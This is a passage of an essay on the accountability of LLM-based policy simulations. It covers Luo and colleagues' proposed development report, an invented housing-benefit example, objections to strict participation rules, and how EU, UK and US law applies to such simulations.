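The two cases need almost opposite protections. At a large event, the planners and the crowd both want everyone to get out safely, and the threat comes from outsiders, so the planners should restrict access to detailed results, as they would with other security plans. They can still publish who commissioned the simulation, who checked it and what its limits are, and let an independent reviewer see the rest.

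In the immigrant case, the government that owns the simulation, or its successor, may be the one to misuse it. Secrecy would then protect the abuser. Public records and legal limits on how officials may use the simulation would help more, but a later government could repeal those limits, so sometimes the safest choice is not to build the simulation.

Participation can increase the risk of misuse. The more openly immigrants describe how they respond to officials, the more useful the simulation becomes to someone who wants to act against immigrants. A community may therefore have good reason to refuse to take part, and its refusal should be taken into account.

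The three preconditions offer little protection against deliberate abuse, because a government that intends to harm a group is unlikely to consult it first. But they can make it harder to present an abusive project as neutral analysis.

### A report for a housing-benefit simulation

Luo and colleagues ask developers to publish a "simulation development and deployment report" and to update it whenever someone applies the simulation to a new problem. They model it on documents some developers already publish with AI models and datasets.

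In the invented entry below, a city wants people to renew their housing benefit online twice a year instead of by post once a year, and uses a simulation to find out what might stop them. The first six rows answer the questions Luo and colleagues list, and the last two cover requirements from their preconditions.

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who built it? | A university team, for the city's housing department. The head of benefits is responsible for its use. |
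| How, and who took part? | The team based 2,000 personas on benefit records with names removed, and ran them with two LLMs. Twelve recipients helped choose the scenarios and outcomes before work began. |
| How was it validated, and is that enough? | An outside reviewer, chosen by the council's audit committee, compared it with a trial of 3,000 recipients. Online renewal raised missed renewals by 5 percentage points in the trial and by 8 in the simulation. That is too inaccurate for forecasting costs. |
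| Who should interpret the results? | Benefits analysts, together with the twelve recipients. |
| How should people use them? | To list possible obstacles and check them with real recipients. Nobody may use them to estimate savings or to assess an individual's claim. They expire after one year. |
| How has the city used it so far? | It produced six possible obstacles, and recipients confirmed two. It missed a third, that some families share one phone. |
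| Whom does it leave out? | People who speak little English and people in temporary housing, because the trial included too few of them. The city will interview both groups. |
| How can people contest it? | Anyone may object or request a new run within 30 days. The council must reply before it votes. |

The validation question is the hardest to answer honestly. Luo and colleagues want developers to explain why their checks are enough to prove that the simulation models the population accurately. In this entry the checks are not enough, so the city uses the simulation only to suggest obstacles, which the city can then confirm by asking people.

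### Does the proposal ask too much?

Critics may ask why an LLM simulation should face stricter rules than an economic forecast, since economists routinely forecast the cost of a benefit reform without asking recipients to choose the variables. Other methods also share the problem with historical data. A regression fitted to the invented city's records, for example, would also predict 200 applications. One possible reply is that the simulation produces first-person statements from simulated tenants, which officials may mistake for consultation with real ones.

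It would be better to base participation and accountability requirements on the decision being made than on the method used, much as the British and European rules on proportionate checking do. Recording who made each choice takes little work and would improve econometric studies too. Co-design takes far more, so it makes most sense when the results concern a marginalised group and a mistake could do lasting harm, and it wouldn't be needed for a decision such as how to reword a letter.

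Luo and colleagues' proposal counts income as a dimension of marginalisation, so its strictest requirements could apply to nearly every simulation of housing benefit. A builder might avoid them by reporting only an overall average, which would hide the harm the proposal is meant to expose.

Participation is also much harder to organise for a country than for a city. Even the sixteen-month stadium project by Li and colleagues involved five officials in the design, but not the graduates or their families. A ministry that simulates 60 million people can't involve them all in the design, and Luo and colleagues don't explain who may speak for a group or how many people are enough. One option is a randomly selected panel, paid for its time, with extra places for the people the policy would affect most. A panel of a hundred people can question assumptions and choose outcomes, but it can't consent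 for everyone else, so elected politicians would still have to be accountable for the decision.

The most serious objection to strict rules is that they could leave vulnerable groups out of the analysis. Suppose a reform affects 10,000 people, and the city can validate its simulation for only 9,000 of them. The simulation predicts that 5% of those 9,000, or 450 people, will lose their benefit by mistake. A council that sees only this number will in effect assume that none of the other 1,000 will lose theirs. If the prediction is right, the total for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 450 to 1,450.

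Luo and colleagues can reply that they restrict only the simulation, not the rest of the analysis, and that simulating a group badly doesn't usefully include it. This is convincing only if the city studies the missing group in some other way. The council should therefore see the whole range, along with the results of interviewing or surveying the 1,000 people left out.

Luo and colleagues expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, and think voluntary rules can work while the field is small. But companies already sell simulated populations to large clients, and a company that keeps its methods secret has little reason to publish a report unless its customers demand one. A public agency can require the report in its contract. Luo and colleagues also appeal to developers' self-interest, noting that public support for nuclear power took more than forty years to recover after the 1979 accident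 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

### What law and official guidance require

Most rules on AI in public decisions protect individuals, such as someone denied a benefit. A policy simulation usually informs a general rule that affects thousands of people without deciding anyone's case, so much of this protection doesn't apply.

**European Union.** The AI Act reserves its most demanding requirements for "high-risk" uses, which include evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits (text of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu). Simulating a policy's effect on a population is not on the list of high-risk uses, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the list is exhaustive. *Essential Services*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives examples of simulation only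 for pricing and the design of insurance products, and the Commission generally places both outside the high-risk categories.

A simulation's risk classification under the AI Act changes if officials apply its results to individuals. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a system that uses aggregate data to anticipate migration flows is not high-risk, but one that applies a group's past rate of overstaying to named travellers is, even if a separate program without AI does the last step. Having a human make the final decision doesn't change the classification either, because it depends on the system's purpose.

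A government could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules while simulating how immigrants as a group would respond to different enforcement strategies, as long as the system assessed no identifiable person. Luo and colleagues fear this kind of misuse. Evelien Brouwer criticised the gap in *EU's AI Act and Migration Control* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), arguing that forecasts of migration trends seem less intrusive but can still threaten the rights of groups. Brouwer also points out that other protections still apply, including data protection law and the right to non-discrimination. For example, a digital twin built from a tenant's personal records would have to comply with data protection law.

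The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not final or binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* describes an amendment that took effect in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. They will apply to the uses on this list from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator.

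British transparency rules may cover some policy simulations. *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* asks public bodies to publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences a decision with public effect. It covers statistical modelling as well as AI, so an econometric model could qualify. An earlier version, *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, counts effects on groups and on eligibility for a programme as public effects. The criteria do not mention simulations, but a simulation that strongly influenced a benefit reform would seem to meet them.

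Algorithmic transparency records became mandatory in 2025 for UK central government departments and certain other national bodies, which had published 125 of them when *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* appeared. City councils don't have to publish these records, and a published record doesn't give anyone a right to contest the tool it describes.

British data protection law provides safeguards for significant decisions about people that are made solely by automated means, according to *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator. A minister who reads a simulation and then changes a general rule has not made such a decision. The law also became more permissive in February 2026, when it moved from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards, as Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a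 post-DUAA world* explains.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), issued by the White House budget director, sets requirements for US federal agencies that use "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact, even with human oversight, if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on, for example, civil rights, safety or access to housing. The agency must test the AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Someone who did not help develop the AI must review the assessment, and a named person must sign to accept the risk. Where appropriate, the agency must also invite public feedback and let affected individuals appeal.

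This comes closer to Luo and colleagues' third precondition than the European rules do, but the reviewer works for the same agency that wants to use the AI. The definition of high-impact AI doesn't mention simulation, and an agency could avoid the requirements by saying that the simulation was only one of several inputs, and so not a principal basis for the decision. It could also call the simulation applied research, which Vought mostly exempts and defines as an investigation into how to achieve a specific practical aim. A study of how to reduce evictions would fit that definition.

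Vought's memo applies only to federal agencies and creates no rights for the public, so an American city that simulates its tenants would have to set its own rules. It could borrow the memo's signature requirement and bar the responsible official from signing until the city has answered the tenants' objections.
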